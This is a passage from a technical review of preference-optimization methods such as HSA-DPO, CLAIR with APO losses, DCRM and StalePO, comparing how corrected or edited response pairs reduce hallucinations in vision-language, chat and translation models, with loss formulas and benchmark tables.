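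Yang and colleagues describe the result as a slightly conservative strategy and say that the missing details are often peripheral, though some in their examples are not. Describing a photo of a young man on concrete steps looking at his phone, the final model mentions the steps, the graffiti, his sweatshirt and his backpack but not the phone. On POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains, the 7B model answered "yes" less often. Its precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6% while its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

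The hallucination rate can be misleading by itself. When Yang and colleagues gave the image part five times its usual weight, the 7B model's hallucination rate on AMBER fell to 9.3%, the lowest they report for that model. But coverage also fell, to 43.5%, and a fifth of the descriptions ended in repetition.

### HSA-DPO reaches a similar score without the extra stage

Yang and colleagues' results table includes HSA-DPO, which corrects errors but skips the fine-tuning. At 13B, its AMBER rate is 13.4%, compared with 12.8% for OPA-DPO, a difference of about six images. Its coverage is almost the same (47.3% against 48.3%).

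*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes HSA-DPO, which trains a detector on a small set of sentences labelled by GPT-4 and GPT-4V. The labels give the type of error, its severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (major) and the reasons for both. The detector checks new answers sentence by sentence, and LLaVA-1.5-13B uses its findings to rewrite the faulty answers. Xiao, Huang and colleagues estimate that 16,000 pairs cost \$600, compared with \$1,600 for feedback from GPT-4V and \$4,800 for human annotation.

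The training loss multiplies the rejected response's term by $S$, the average severity per sentence:

$$\ell_{\text{HSA}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-S\,\log\rho(y_l)]\bigr)$$

The weighting is meant to penalize serious errors more heavily. But accurate sentences count as zero in the average, so an answer with one major error in five sentences has $S=0.6$, which is a lighter penalty than in ordinary DPO. In corrected pairs, the weighting also stops the shared prefix $p$ from cancelling, so $p$ contributes $(1-S)\log\rho(p)$ to the margin. Training therefore favours making the shared text more probable when $S$ is below 1, much like a weak anchor, and less probable when $S$ is above 1.

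Most of HSA-DPO's improvement came from its corrected pairs rather than its severity weights, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs gave an AMBER rate of 15.5%. By comparison, Yang and colleagues obtained 27.5% at 13B from DPO on GPT-4V's corrections without fine-tuning. Corrected pairs can evidently work well without that fine-tuning.

The result may still be compatible with the idea behind the remedy, because the rewriter and the model in training were both LLaVA 1.5. LLaVA's rewrites are probably in words that LLaVA would use, which would make them on-policy in the loose sense. Results for a second model fit this explanation. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on LLaVA's rewrites of Qwen's answers, the AMBER rate fell by 39%, from 31.0% to 19.0%, compared with a 58% reduction for LLaVA (using Yang and colleagues' starting figure of 31.8%). This comparison isn't conclusive, because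 the two models differ in many other ways. HSA-DPO also used more pairs than OPA-DPO (8,000 versus 4,800).

When LLaVA rewrote its answers without the detector's findings, the wording was still familiar, but the trained model's AMBER rate was 32.4%, no better than the untrained model's. LLaVA could correct an error when told where it was and why it was wrong, but it couldn't reliably find its own errors.

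### HA-DPO puts both responses in the same style

An earlier method, HA-DPO, deals with borrowed wording by putting both the chosen and rejected responses in GPT-4's words. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, had GPT-4 correct image descriptions using the human annotations in Visual Genome, a large collection of labelled images. The corrected descriptions had a different distribution of log-likelihoods from the originals, and the researchers worried that DPO would teach the model to prefer GPT-4's style. They therefore had GPT-4 rewrite both versions three times without changing what each one claimed.

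Their tests on MiniGPT-4 suggest the mismatch was a problem. They measured repetition by the share of four-word sequences in a description that were distinct, and the untrained model scored 98.0%.

| $\beta$ | Corrections as written | Both responses rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 90.0% |
| 0.3 | 62.3% | 93.4% |
| 0.5 | 74.6% | 93.9% |
| 1.0 | 91.8% | 95.4% |

Without the rewriting, a model trained with $\beta=0.1$ mostly repeated itself. A larger $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to the reference model, prevented most of the damage.

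GPT-4 made much more than minimal edits, which may be why the mismatch was so harmful. In one example, a model described skiers on a snowy slope under a blue sky with some clouds. GPT-4 marked the sky as a hallucination because no annotation mentioned it, and replaced the sentence with one about helmets and ski poles. The rewriting also left some differences in style. The rewritten versions of the faulty description are longer and more ornate, with a "vibrant blue sky" and a thirst for adventure, while the rewritten corrections are short and plain.

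HA-DPO loses one of the main advantages of a corrected pair. Its rejected response describes the model's mistake in words the model didn't generate, so both responses are off-policy. The gains in long descriptions were small, with GPT-4 judging 36.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's sentences to be hallucinated before training and 34.0% after. Yang and colleagues found no improvement when they retested the trained model on AMBER (35.6%, against 34.7% for the original model). MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE rose from 51% to 86%, but before training it had answered "yes" to almost every question.

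### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly repeats the on-policy objection and supports it with comparisons between whole responses. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* adds a theorem about a single training step. If the model's most likely next word is a hallucination and off-policy training raises the probability of some other word $z$, the hallucination remains more likely than every correct word except $z$. In a corrected pair, $z$ is the correct word, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the hallucination stays ahead of the correction. DPO on such a pair also directly lowers the probability of the hallucinated word.

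The same paper compares two sets of preference pairs with the same rejected responses. In one set the chosen responses are accurate samples from the model, and in the other they are ground-truth answers from existing datasets. Before training, 48.7% of the model's descriptions on Object HalBench contained invented objects. Training with its own samples reduced this to 13.7%, and training with the ground-truth answers, which are off-policy, reduced it to 24.3%. However, the ground-truth answers were entirely different texts from the rejected responses, and the experiment did not test lightly edited responses.

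*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) provides stronger evidence that it matters which model writes the responses. The method gives a model a list of objects that another model has confirmed are in the image, samples several descriptions, and has a judge pick the best and worst for DPO. Nam and Jeong kept the lists fixed and varied only which model wrote the descriptions used to train LLaVA-1.5-7B. The score is the average of five hallucination measures, and lower is better.

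| Writer of both responses | Score after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.0 |

Training pairs from much stronger models were much less useful than LLaVA's own samples, which brought the score down to 7.1 even without the object lists. But the outside models wrote both the rejected and the chosen responses, so LLaVA couldn't learn from its own mistakes. The experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of unfamiliar wording in the chosen response.

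Their main comparison also includes OPA-DPO and HSA-DPO, and its AMBER scores (lower is better) differ from those in Yang and colleagues' paper. At 13B, OPA-DPO scores 9.4% and HSA-DPO 12.2%, a clearer lead than Yang and colleagues reported, though HSA-DPO is one point ahead on Object HalBench. OPA-DPO scores 13.7% at 7B, so the larger model does better here. Yang and colleagues found the reverse, with OPA-DPO scoring 12.8% at 13B and 11.6% at 7B.

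SENTINEL, which builds pairs one sentence at a time, scores 13.6% at 7B in the same comparison, practically the same as OPA-DPO. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, designed it to avoid rewriting because they, too, were concerned that outside edits would not match the model's distribution. Both sentences in a pair are sampled from the model as continuations of the same accurate text, so they share their whole prefix, as a corrected pair does. No text follows them that could contain errors dependent on earlier ones. The two sentences can still differ in more than the false words.

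Other methods help the model write the improved response itself. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) argues that edited responses lie partly outside the model's support, and uses hints to get a better response from the model. *InCo-DPO* (2025) has the model rewrite a stronger model's answer in its own words. The results depended heavily on the rewriting prompt. With a prompt that suited Gemma-2, Llama-3's rewrites could get lower reward-model scores than its ordinary samples, even though the answers it was rewriting had high scores.

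## Revised against resampled responses: CLAIR

The most controlled comparison of revised and resampled responses is by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They kept the prompts and the trained model the same and varied how they built the pairs, whereas other comparisons usually also change things such as the number of pairs, the prompts or the model that made the mistakes. In their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), a stronger model revises the trained model's own response. They trained for general chat, so the results apply to factual accuracy only indirectly.

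### Four kinds of pair from the same prompts

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four kinds of response pairs, using 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. "Shared tokens" is the fraction of tokens found in either response that appear in both. Edit distance is measured in characters.

| Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Shared tokens | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
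| Revised (CLAIR) | GPT-4-turbo's revision of the rejected response | Llama's own sample | 43% | 1,108 |
| Own samples | The better of two Llama samples, as judged by GPT-4-turbo | The other sample | 39% | 1,258 |
| Other models' samples | The better of two responses from other models | The other response | 18% | 1,203 |
| Fresh answers | A new answer from GPT-4-turbo | Llama's own sample | 24% | 1,607 |

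Filtering out badly formatted outputs and revisions that changed the length too much left about 29,000 pairs of each kind, except for the pairs made from the model's own samples, all 32,000 of which remained.

In the revision prompt, GPT-4-turbo plays a teacher who should "minimally improve a student's answer" and copy whatever needs no correction. But the revised answer is also supposed to be clearer and more engaging, as well as more correct. In one example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one place and three in another. GPT-4-turbo changes the two to three, but it also adds a percentage, praises Paris as a culinary capital and removes a closing question to the user. Most of the differences between the two answers therefore have nothing to do with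 the error.

### APO-zero and APO-down

Two of the five losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested are new. They belong to the anchored preference optimization (APO) family. With $r(y)=\beta\log\rho(y)$, the losses for one pair are

$$\ell_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma\bigl(r(y_w)\bigr)+\sigma\bigl(r(y_l)\bigr)$$

$$\ell_{\text{down}}=\sigma\bigl(r(y_w)\bigr)-\sigma\bigl(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\bigr)$$

APO-zero pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. APO-down pushes both down, and the rejected one further.

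The choice between APO-zero and APO-down depends on whether the chosen responses are better than what the model already writes. Suppose the chosen responses deserve 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6. A model that usually writes 5-out-of-10 answers would improve by imitating the chosen responses, so APO-zero suits it. A model that usually earns 9 would get worse by imitating them, but it can still learn from what makes an 8 better than a 6, so APO-down suits it. In the dataset of other models' samples, models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses. GPT-4-turbo's revisions, by contrast, improve on the model's own responses. A successful factual correction does too, unless the text being corrected came from an older, weaker model, as can happen with corrected translations.

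The two outcomes for Lindqvist's date show what APO-zero does and doesn't prevent. The true date gains probability in outcome A. In outcome B it loses half its probability, but the false date loses far more. With $\beta=0.1$, the losses are:

| | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome A | 0.555 | −0.075 | −0.034 |
| Outcome B | 0.498 | −0.107 | −0.125 |

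Even APO-zero has a lower loss for B, because the false date's probability has fallen so far. APO-zero's protection appears when the probabilities of both dates approach zero. The DPO loss can then still approach its minimum, while the APO-zero loss returns to 0, its value before training.

At the first step, APO-zero and DPO update the model in the same direction. They later diverge because DPO applies one shared weight to the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one, whereas APO-zero weights each push by $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which shrinks as that response's probability moves away from its starting value. If every token of a 150-token rejected response becomes 18% less likely, the downward push falls to under a fifth of its original strength, while a chosen response whose probability has barely changed still gets nearly the full upward push.

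This causes a problem when the two responses are nearly identical. Once their weights differ, the opposing updates to the probability of the shared prefix no longer cancel. If the rejected response has moved further, the prefix becomes more probable, including any error in it that the editor missed.

### Results by data and loss

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions drawn from 16 existing benchmarks. GPT-3.5-turbo checks each response against a known answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.45% before the extra training, 17 points behind GPT-4-turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama for 18 epochs with each combination of data and loss, saving a checkpoint after each epoch. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the best of the 18 checkpoints on the June 2024 questions. The SFT column is for training on only the chosen responses, and its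 first figure is the corrected one from the paper's journal version.

| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.95 |
| Own samples | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 | +0.65 |
| Other models' samples | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 | −1.95 |
| Fresh answers | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 | +2.45 |

Training on revised pairs with APO-zero produced the largest gain, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. With DPO, the revised pairs produced almost no gain, and Llama's own ranked samples did much better. The case for revisions in this experiment therefore depends on replacing DPO, the usual loss. Ranked samples also beat corrections in FENCE's biography experiments, which used DPO after fine-tuning.

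The other rows broadly match the theory behind APO. APO-down worked best on other models' samples, most of which are worse than Llama's own answers. On the revised pairs, it left every checkpoint worse than the original model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. DPO behaved like APO-zero in the first steps and then like APO-down, the loss that did the most harm on revised pairs. This later behaviour is likelihood displacement, and on revised pairs it came with a poor test score.

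(A fifth loss, KTO-pair, requires the chosen response to gain more than the model's average drift from the reference model. It gained 2.15 points on revised pairs.)

### How large is the lead?

The next table covers the same original model, training data and checkpoints, but uses different tests. The August version of MixEval-Hard has different questions. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare open-ended answers with a baseline's, and adjusts the win rate for length. The AlpacaEval figures are averages over the two checkpoints with the best MixEval-Hard scores.

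| Change in score | Revised, DPO | Own samples, DPO | Revised, APO-zero | Own samples, APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June questions, best checkpoint | +0.55 | +4.00 | +7.65 | +4.65 |
| June questions, average of 18 | −1.68 | +0.56 | +2.93 | +0.02 |
| August questions, best checkpoint | +5.05 | +5.20 | +5.95 | +5.35 |
| August questions, average of 18 | +2.77 | +2.71 | +4.39 | +2.19 |
| AlpacaEval | +2.65 | +4.98 | +5.08 | +5.51 |

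On the August questions, the revised pairs' lead at the best checkpoint shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.6. DPO's failure on revised pairs also nearly disappears, with a gain of 5.05 points. On AlpacaEval, the model's own samples are ahead, and their gain of 7.63 with APO-down is the highest for any combination. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because it has known answers and took few enough resources to run on every checkpoint. That is reasonable for a question about accuracy, but it makes the difference in results between the benchmark's two versions more important.

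Picking the best of 18 checkpoints by their test scores also inflates the gains. The scores for revised pairs with APO-zero had a standard deviation of 1.98 points on the June questions. If that spread were pure noise, the best of 18 would typically beat the average by about 3.6 points. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on the other would be fairer.

The averages avoid this problem, and revised pairs still lead the model's own samples by 1.33 points on both sets of questions when each dataset is used with its best loss. A score on the 988 June questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Averaging 18 checkpoints from the same run doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. The lead is probably real for APO-zero, but it is small.

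The breakdown by source is more relevant to factual accuracy. TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, supplies 267 of the June questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, supplies 231. The table gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint for each dataset.

| Questions | Before training | Revised | Own samples | Other models' samples | Fresh answers (SFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
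| TriviaQA | 34.3% | 49.2% | 42.4% | 43.7% | 39.8% |
| MMLU | 43.7% | 39.0% | 42.0% | 36.8% | 34.6% |

More than half of the revised pairs' total gain comes from TriviaQA, and so does most of their lead over own samples. The model is unlikely to have learned this much trivia from revised chat answers. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose with all four datasets while accuracy on MMLU fell with all four, which looks more like a change in how the model answers, such as committing to an answer more often. MixEval-Hard does not measure false claims in long responses, so a model that commits to answers more often could do better on TriviaQA and still write less accurate biographies.

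### Is minimal contrast the cause?

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the success of revised pairs to contrastiveness, meaning that the two responses differ mostly in ways that matter. Their evidence is a comparison with the dataset of fresh answers. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses in both datasets, but only the revisions stayed close to Llama's text. Under every loss that compared the two responses, training on the revised pairs improved results on the June questions, while training on the fresh answers worsened them.

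The SFT results strengthen this argument. When Llama only imitated the chosen responses, the fresh answers improved it more than the revisions did on both sets of questions (2.45 against 0.95 and 5.05 against 2.70). So the fresh answers were good examples, and the damage came from contrasting them with Llama's samples. Llama could lower its loss by learning any difference between GPT-4-turbo's writing and its own.

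This supports avoiding large, irrelevant differences, but it doesn't show that minimally edited pairs are better than ordinary pairs of samples. The average edit distance between a revision and its original was 1,108 characters, roughly a paragraph and only 12% less than the distance between two of Llama's own samples. If that 12% explains why revisions did better than Llama's own samples, a small reduction in distance has a surprisingly large effect.

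A simpler explanation for that lead is that GPT-4-turbo wrote better responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues acknowledge that the revisions may be far better than Llama's usual answers, whereas the better of two samples is only slightly better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* supports this explanation with an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter chat model. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval. Widening the gap by using worse rejected responses, with the chosen ones unchanged, added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

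The fresh answers were good and still did harm, so quality can't be the whole explanation. The theory in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. A revised pair strongly violates that assumption, because the reviser starts from the rejected response. The most plausible reading of the two papers together is that good chosen responses help as long as training on the pair doesn't also teach the model a new style.

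Another experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues is a more direct test, although they don't use it as one. They split each pair into two training examples, one marked good and one marked bad, and trained with an unpaired version of APO-zero. The paired loss is already a sum of one term for each response, so splitting it doesn't change the mathematics. But the two responses can now be in different updates, in which case the pushes on their shared words don't cancel immediately.

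| Average change over 18 checkpoints | Paired APO-zero | Unpaired APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Revised, June questions | +2.93 | −1.49 |
| Revised, August questions | +4.39 | +1.13 |
| Own samples, June questions | +0.02 | +1.31 |
| Own samples, August questions | +2.19 | +3.92 |

Splitting hurt the revised pairs and slightly helped the model's own samples. This at most suggests that revisions benefit from a direct comparison of similar texts, because the unpaired training presumably also took twice as many steps with half as much text in each, and KTO, another unpaired loss, did well on the revised responses, with average gains of 1.47 and 4.12.

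In the journal version, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that the best amount of revision remains unclear, and they propose a series of datasets with increasingly heavy revisions. For factual accuracy, the most useful addition would be a dataset whose reviser corrects false statements without trying to change clarity or engagement.

The lead also doesn't depend on revisions being on-policy. On the held-out pairs, Llama assigned high probability to its own samples and low probability to GPT-4-turbo's revisions. Training on revised pairs narrowed this gap, and the model improved even though the rejected responses remained more probable than the chosen ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that DPO-style training can't use improbable chosen responses, though revisions worded more like Llama's own responses might have worked better.

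### DCRM: quality gap relative to distance

A small difference between two responses is useful only if it is the right difference. Huang and Goyal turn this idea into a score for preference pairs, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits between them, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A high score means a large gain in quality for the amount of text that changed.

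A one-word correction scores very high on this measure. Llama-2's own samples differ on average by 427 edits, 32 in log-probability and 0.028 in reward. Changing 1912 to 1907 takes one edit and, with the probabilities used earlier, changes the log-probability by about 3. Even if the difference in reward were only a tenth of the average, the correction would have about nine times the DCRM of a pair with the average values. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, since none of Huang and Goyal's pairs came from revisions, and the benefit of a higher score levelled off at the top of their range.

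Their datasets used 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows some of the DPO results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, reports how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's.

| Training pairs | Token edits | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| Best and worst of five own samples | 427 | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| One Gemma-2 and one Mistral response, ranked by the reward model | 542 | 14.1 | 10.6 |
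| The same responses, with Gemma-2's always chosen | 542 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Own samples, pair with the highest DCRM | 370 | 22.4 | 16.1 |
| Own samples, pair with the smallest distance | – | 14.8 | 13.0 |

Across all the datasets, average DCRM correlated with the gain on AlpacaEval at 0.59, slightly more strongly than edit distance or the probability difference did alone. The correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations.

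The fourth row resembles D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' fresh answers because the stronger model always writes the preferred response. Huang and Goyal found that a model trained on these pairs used more emojis and bold text, both of which were more common in Gemma-2's responses. In a similar test on school mathematics, they trained Llama-2 to prefer human solutions to its own. Its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and it filled its answers with digits and meaningless calculations. In both cases, the model learned the style of the chosen writer instead of the intended skill.

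The last row shows why small distance should not be a goal in itself. Selecting pairs only for similarity lost most of the benefit of preference training, since two samples that barely differ may be equally good or equally wrong. A sound factual correction avoids this problem because the few words it changes are the ones that were false, but a cosmetic edit does not avoid it, however short the edit is.

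Selecting pairs by DCRM barely changed the results for Llama-2's own samples. It helped more with Llama-3.2-1B, raising the AlpacaEval score from 22.8 to 24.8, and most when the two responses came from different models, raising it from 20.0 to 24.5. For those mixed pairs, choosing the largest reward difference among the same candidates reached 21.7, so taking distance into account helped.

Huang and Goyal object that CLAIR needs a stronger model to write the revisions. *SPaR* (2024) avoids this for instruction-following by having the model refine its own failed responses. A single attempt often fails, so the method generates several refinements, judges each one and keeps refining until it finds a response that follows the instruction. That response becomes the chosen one, and the original failed response becomes the rejected one. To correct factual errors this way, the model would also need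 a reliable way to tell when a refinement is true.

### Edited responses in Llama 3.1

Meta used human edits at a much larger scale when it developed the Llama 3.1 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators saw responses from two different models, chose the better one and rated how much better it was. They could then improve the chosen response by editing it or by giving the model feedback and asking for a new version. Some prompts therefore have three responses, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third.

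The edit starts from the better response, whereas a corrected pair is made by repairing the rejected one. The better response and its edited version could still form a corrected pair if the annotator changed only false statements, but Meta instructed annotators to improve the response in general. Meta also discarded pairs with similar responses and kept those in which annotators had rated one as better or significantly better than the other. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that Meta was trying to increase differences in quality, not to create minimal contrasts.

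Meta says it used the three-way ranking to train its reward model, but its description of DPO doesn't mention the edited responses. Meta also doesn't report a comparison with and without the edits. Llama 3.1 therefore shows that a major developer found editing practical, but not how much it helped.

To train the model to use tools such as search engines, annotators compared two possible messages at each step and edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message, much as a biography in EVER continues from a repaired sentence.

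Meta's DPO recipe also addresses two of the problems that nearly identical responses raise. It leaves special formatting tokens out of the loss, because their presence in both responses had led to repetition and abrupt endings. Meta hypothesizes that the loss tries to raise and lower the probability of such shared tokens at the same time. Ordinary words that both responses share stay in the loss. The recipe also adds a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep the chosen response from losing probability.

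For factual accuracy, Meta used a different approach. It generated questions from passages in the pretraining data, sampled the model's answers several times and checked them against the passage. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 generated a refusal to use as the training response. Meta's stated aim was to teach the model to "know what it knows" without adding knowledge. In those cases, a factual correction would have supplied the right answer, which the model had shown it didn't know.

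## Corrections made to an older model: translation post-edits and StalePO

In post-editing, a human translator corrects a machine-drafted translation before publication. Translation companies have collected pairs of drafts and corrected versions for years. These resemble pairs made by correcting a model's factual errors, but translators fix style, fluency and terminology as well as mistranslations, so experiments on post-edits test this way of building pairs more than factual accuracy. The draft also usually comes from a different system than the one being trained, often one the company has since replaced.

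### Post-edits as preference pairs

Companies typically publish the corrected translation and discard the draft. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue for keeping the draft because, together with the correction, it provides a reliable preference. As with RAG-HAT's rewrites, nobody has to rank two flawed texts. Earlier research had found such rankings of translations less reliable than five-point ratings.

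Berger and colleagues used 7,000 English–German post-edits of Wikipedia text and 9,290 English–Russian ones from the localization of Microsoft Office. Translators had left 57% of the Russian drafts unchanged, compared with 6% of the German ones. Berger and colleagues trained Tower Base, a multilingual language model that had written none of the drafts.

In place of DPO they used identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss is

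$$\ell_{\text{IPO}}=\Bigl(\bar M-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Bigr)^2$$

where $\bar M$ is DPO's margin computed from average log-probabilities per token. IPO is meant to stop widening the margin once it reaches a target, whereas DPO always benefits from a wider one. With $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, but on the German test data IPO moved the margin by less than 0.1. It therefore never came near the point where it would stop pushing.

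The table shows translation quality, measured by the automatic metric XCOMET-XXL, and the share of edited test pairs in which the model assigns the corrected text a higher average log-probability than the draft.

| Training of Tower Base | Quality, German | Quality, Russian | Prefers correction, German | Prefers correction, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuning on post-edits | 97.0 | 93.6 | 61.7% | 57.2% |
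| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO with a likelihood term | 97.6 | 94.8 | 69.3% | 68.4% |

(The untrained model did badly in Russian because it often translated the instruction instead of the source text.)

Fine-tuning on the corrected translations also made the uncorrected drafts more probable, although the model never trained on them. The two texts share most of their words, so training on one raises the probability of the other. In Russian, the drafts gained more than the corrections. Following fine-tuning with preference training (IPO) widened the gap between corrections and drafts. In German, the average gap in log-probability per token was 0.049 before training, 0.073 after fine-tuning, and 0.157 after IPO.

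IPO alone lowered the probability of both the German drafts and their corrections, which is likelihood displacement on real edits. Fine-tuning before IPO kept the corrections above their original probability, while the drafts stayed near or below theirs. However, these edits were much heavier than a changed date, with about 36 word edits per 100 words needed to turn a draft into its correction on the German test set.

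Adding preference training improves quality modestly, by about half a point in German and one point in Russian. These gains were measured with automatic metrics, and a smaller version of XCOMET was also used to decide when to stop training. Fine-tuning followed by preference training beat fine-tuning alone on a separate metric, MetricX, as well.

### Mistakes that a new model repeats

Corrections to an old system's output are most useful for training a new system if the new one makes the same mistakes. Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, measured this on terms with several valid translations. The English word "transfer" has 27 German equivalents in their dictionary, including "Übertragung" for data and "Übergabe" for goods. They collected 123,518 post-edits of output from several older systems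 in which the translator had replaced one dictionary term with another. These edits are similar to correcting a date, because both replace one plausible answer with another.

After ordinary fine-tuning on these post-edits, a seven-billion-parameter Tower model chose the right term 53.7% of the time, up from 36.1%. But 34.4% of the time it made exactly the same mistake as the old translation, so many of the old corrections still applied to the new model. Perhaps both systems default to the most common translation of a word.

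Further experiments compared losses on the whole translation with losses on the term alone. Preference training on whole translations, combined with a likelihood term, raised accuracy to 54.6%. Restricting the preference loss to the term's tokens raised it to 55.6%, and using both kinds of loss on both the term and the full text raised it to 56.3%. The last two gains were statistically significant. Likelihood training on the correct term alone, which doesn't use the old translation, reached 56.1%. That gain wasn't significant, and general translation quality fell slightly, but the result suggests that most of the benefit came from focusing on the correct term rather than contrasting it with the wrong one.

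Reusing old corrections is already commercial practice. In *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) trained the successors to Tower V2 partly on post-edits of its translations. They saw little or no improvement in translation from DPO over fine-tuning, so they switched to weighted preference optimization, which gives more weight to pairs that are more probable under the current model. They mixed the post-edits with much other preference data and didn't test the post-edits separately.

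### When the new model is better than the correction

A post-edit of an older model's translation can correct real errors and still be worse overall than a newer model's translation. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) call this the stale preference problem. The post-edit is better in a few respects, such as following a company's style guide, but worse in most others. A model that imitates it may learn the older model's clumsy phrasing along with the better style.

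Dhaipule and colleagues at Amazon compared 24,220 English–Hindi post-edits with the old system's drafts and with translations by GPT-OSS 120B, the open model they wanted to improve. They measured translation edit rate, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length. The average rate was 0.426 between the post-edits and the old drafts, and 0.517 between the post-edits and GPT-OSS 120B's translations. Of the post-edits, 55.3% were closer to the old draft and 23.7% were closer to GPT-OSS 120B's translation.

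If translators had worked from scratch, we would expect the stronger model's output to be closer to their text, so the difference is good evidence that they kept some of the older model's wording. But a rate of 0.426 still means more than 40 edits per 100 words, so these pairs are far from minimal corrections.

### The StalePO loss

StalePO adds a third text to each pair, the new model's own translation $y_b$, sampled before training. Its loss is

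$$\ell=\sigma(\tilde r_w)-\sigma(\tilde r_w-\tilde r_l)+\lambda\max\bigl(0,\,-\log\rho(y_b)\bigr)$$

$$\tilde r(y)=\beta\Bigl[\log\rho(y)+\alpha\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\tilde r_w$ and $\tilde r_l$ are the values of $\tilde r$ for the chosen and rejected responses, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$.

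The two terms with $\sigma$ have the form of APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses and lowers that of the rejected one more. The model can then learn how the correction differs from the draft without becoming more likely to produce either.

The $\lambda$ term is an anchor with the same form as DPO-Positive's penalty, but it applies to the model's own translation instead of the chosen response.

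The sum inside $\tilde r$ compares the trained model's full next-token distribution with the reference model's at every position. The loss favours a low $\tilde r_l$, so it penalises any drift from the reference model along the rejected text. This limits where the displaced probability can go.

StalePO treats the words that the two responses share differently from DPO. In the Lindqvist pair, the first update under StalePO's preference terms pushes 1912 and the shared prefix down equally hard and does not push 1907 either way. Under DPO, the prefix cancels. Pushing the prefix down makes sense for stale data, because the old system wrote those words. In a fresh factual correction, however, the shared words are mostly true and the model wrote them itself, so training would make true statements less probable. The anchor would not solve this, because the model's own response would then be the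 text containing the error.

### Results in Hindi and Turkish

For Hindi, Dhaipule and colleagues kept about 24,000 post-edits in which translators had made the language more conversational or fixed punctuation. They trained GPT-OSS 120B with several losses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 5,000 test segments in seven categories, including style, fluency and accuracy (mistranslations, omissions and additions). The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of segments that passed.

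| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on post-edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| APO-down | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| DPO with the anchor | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
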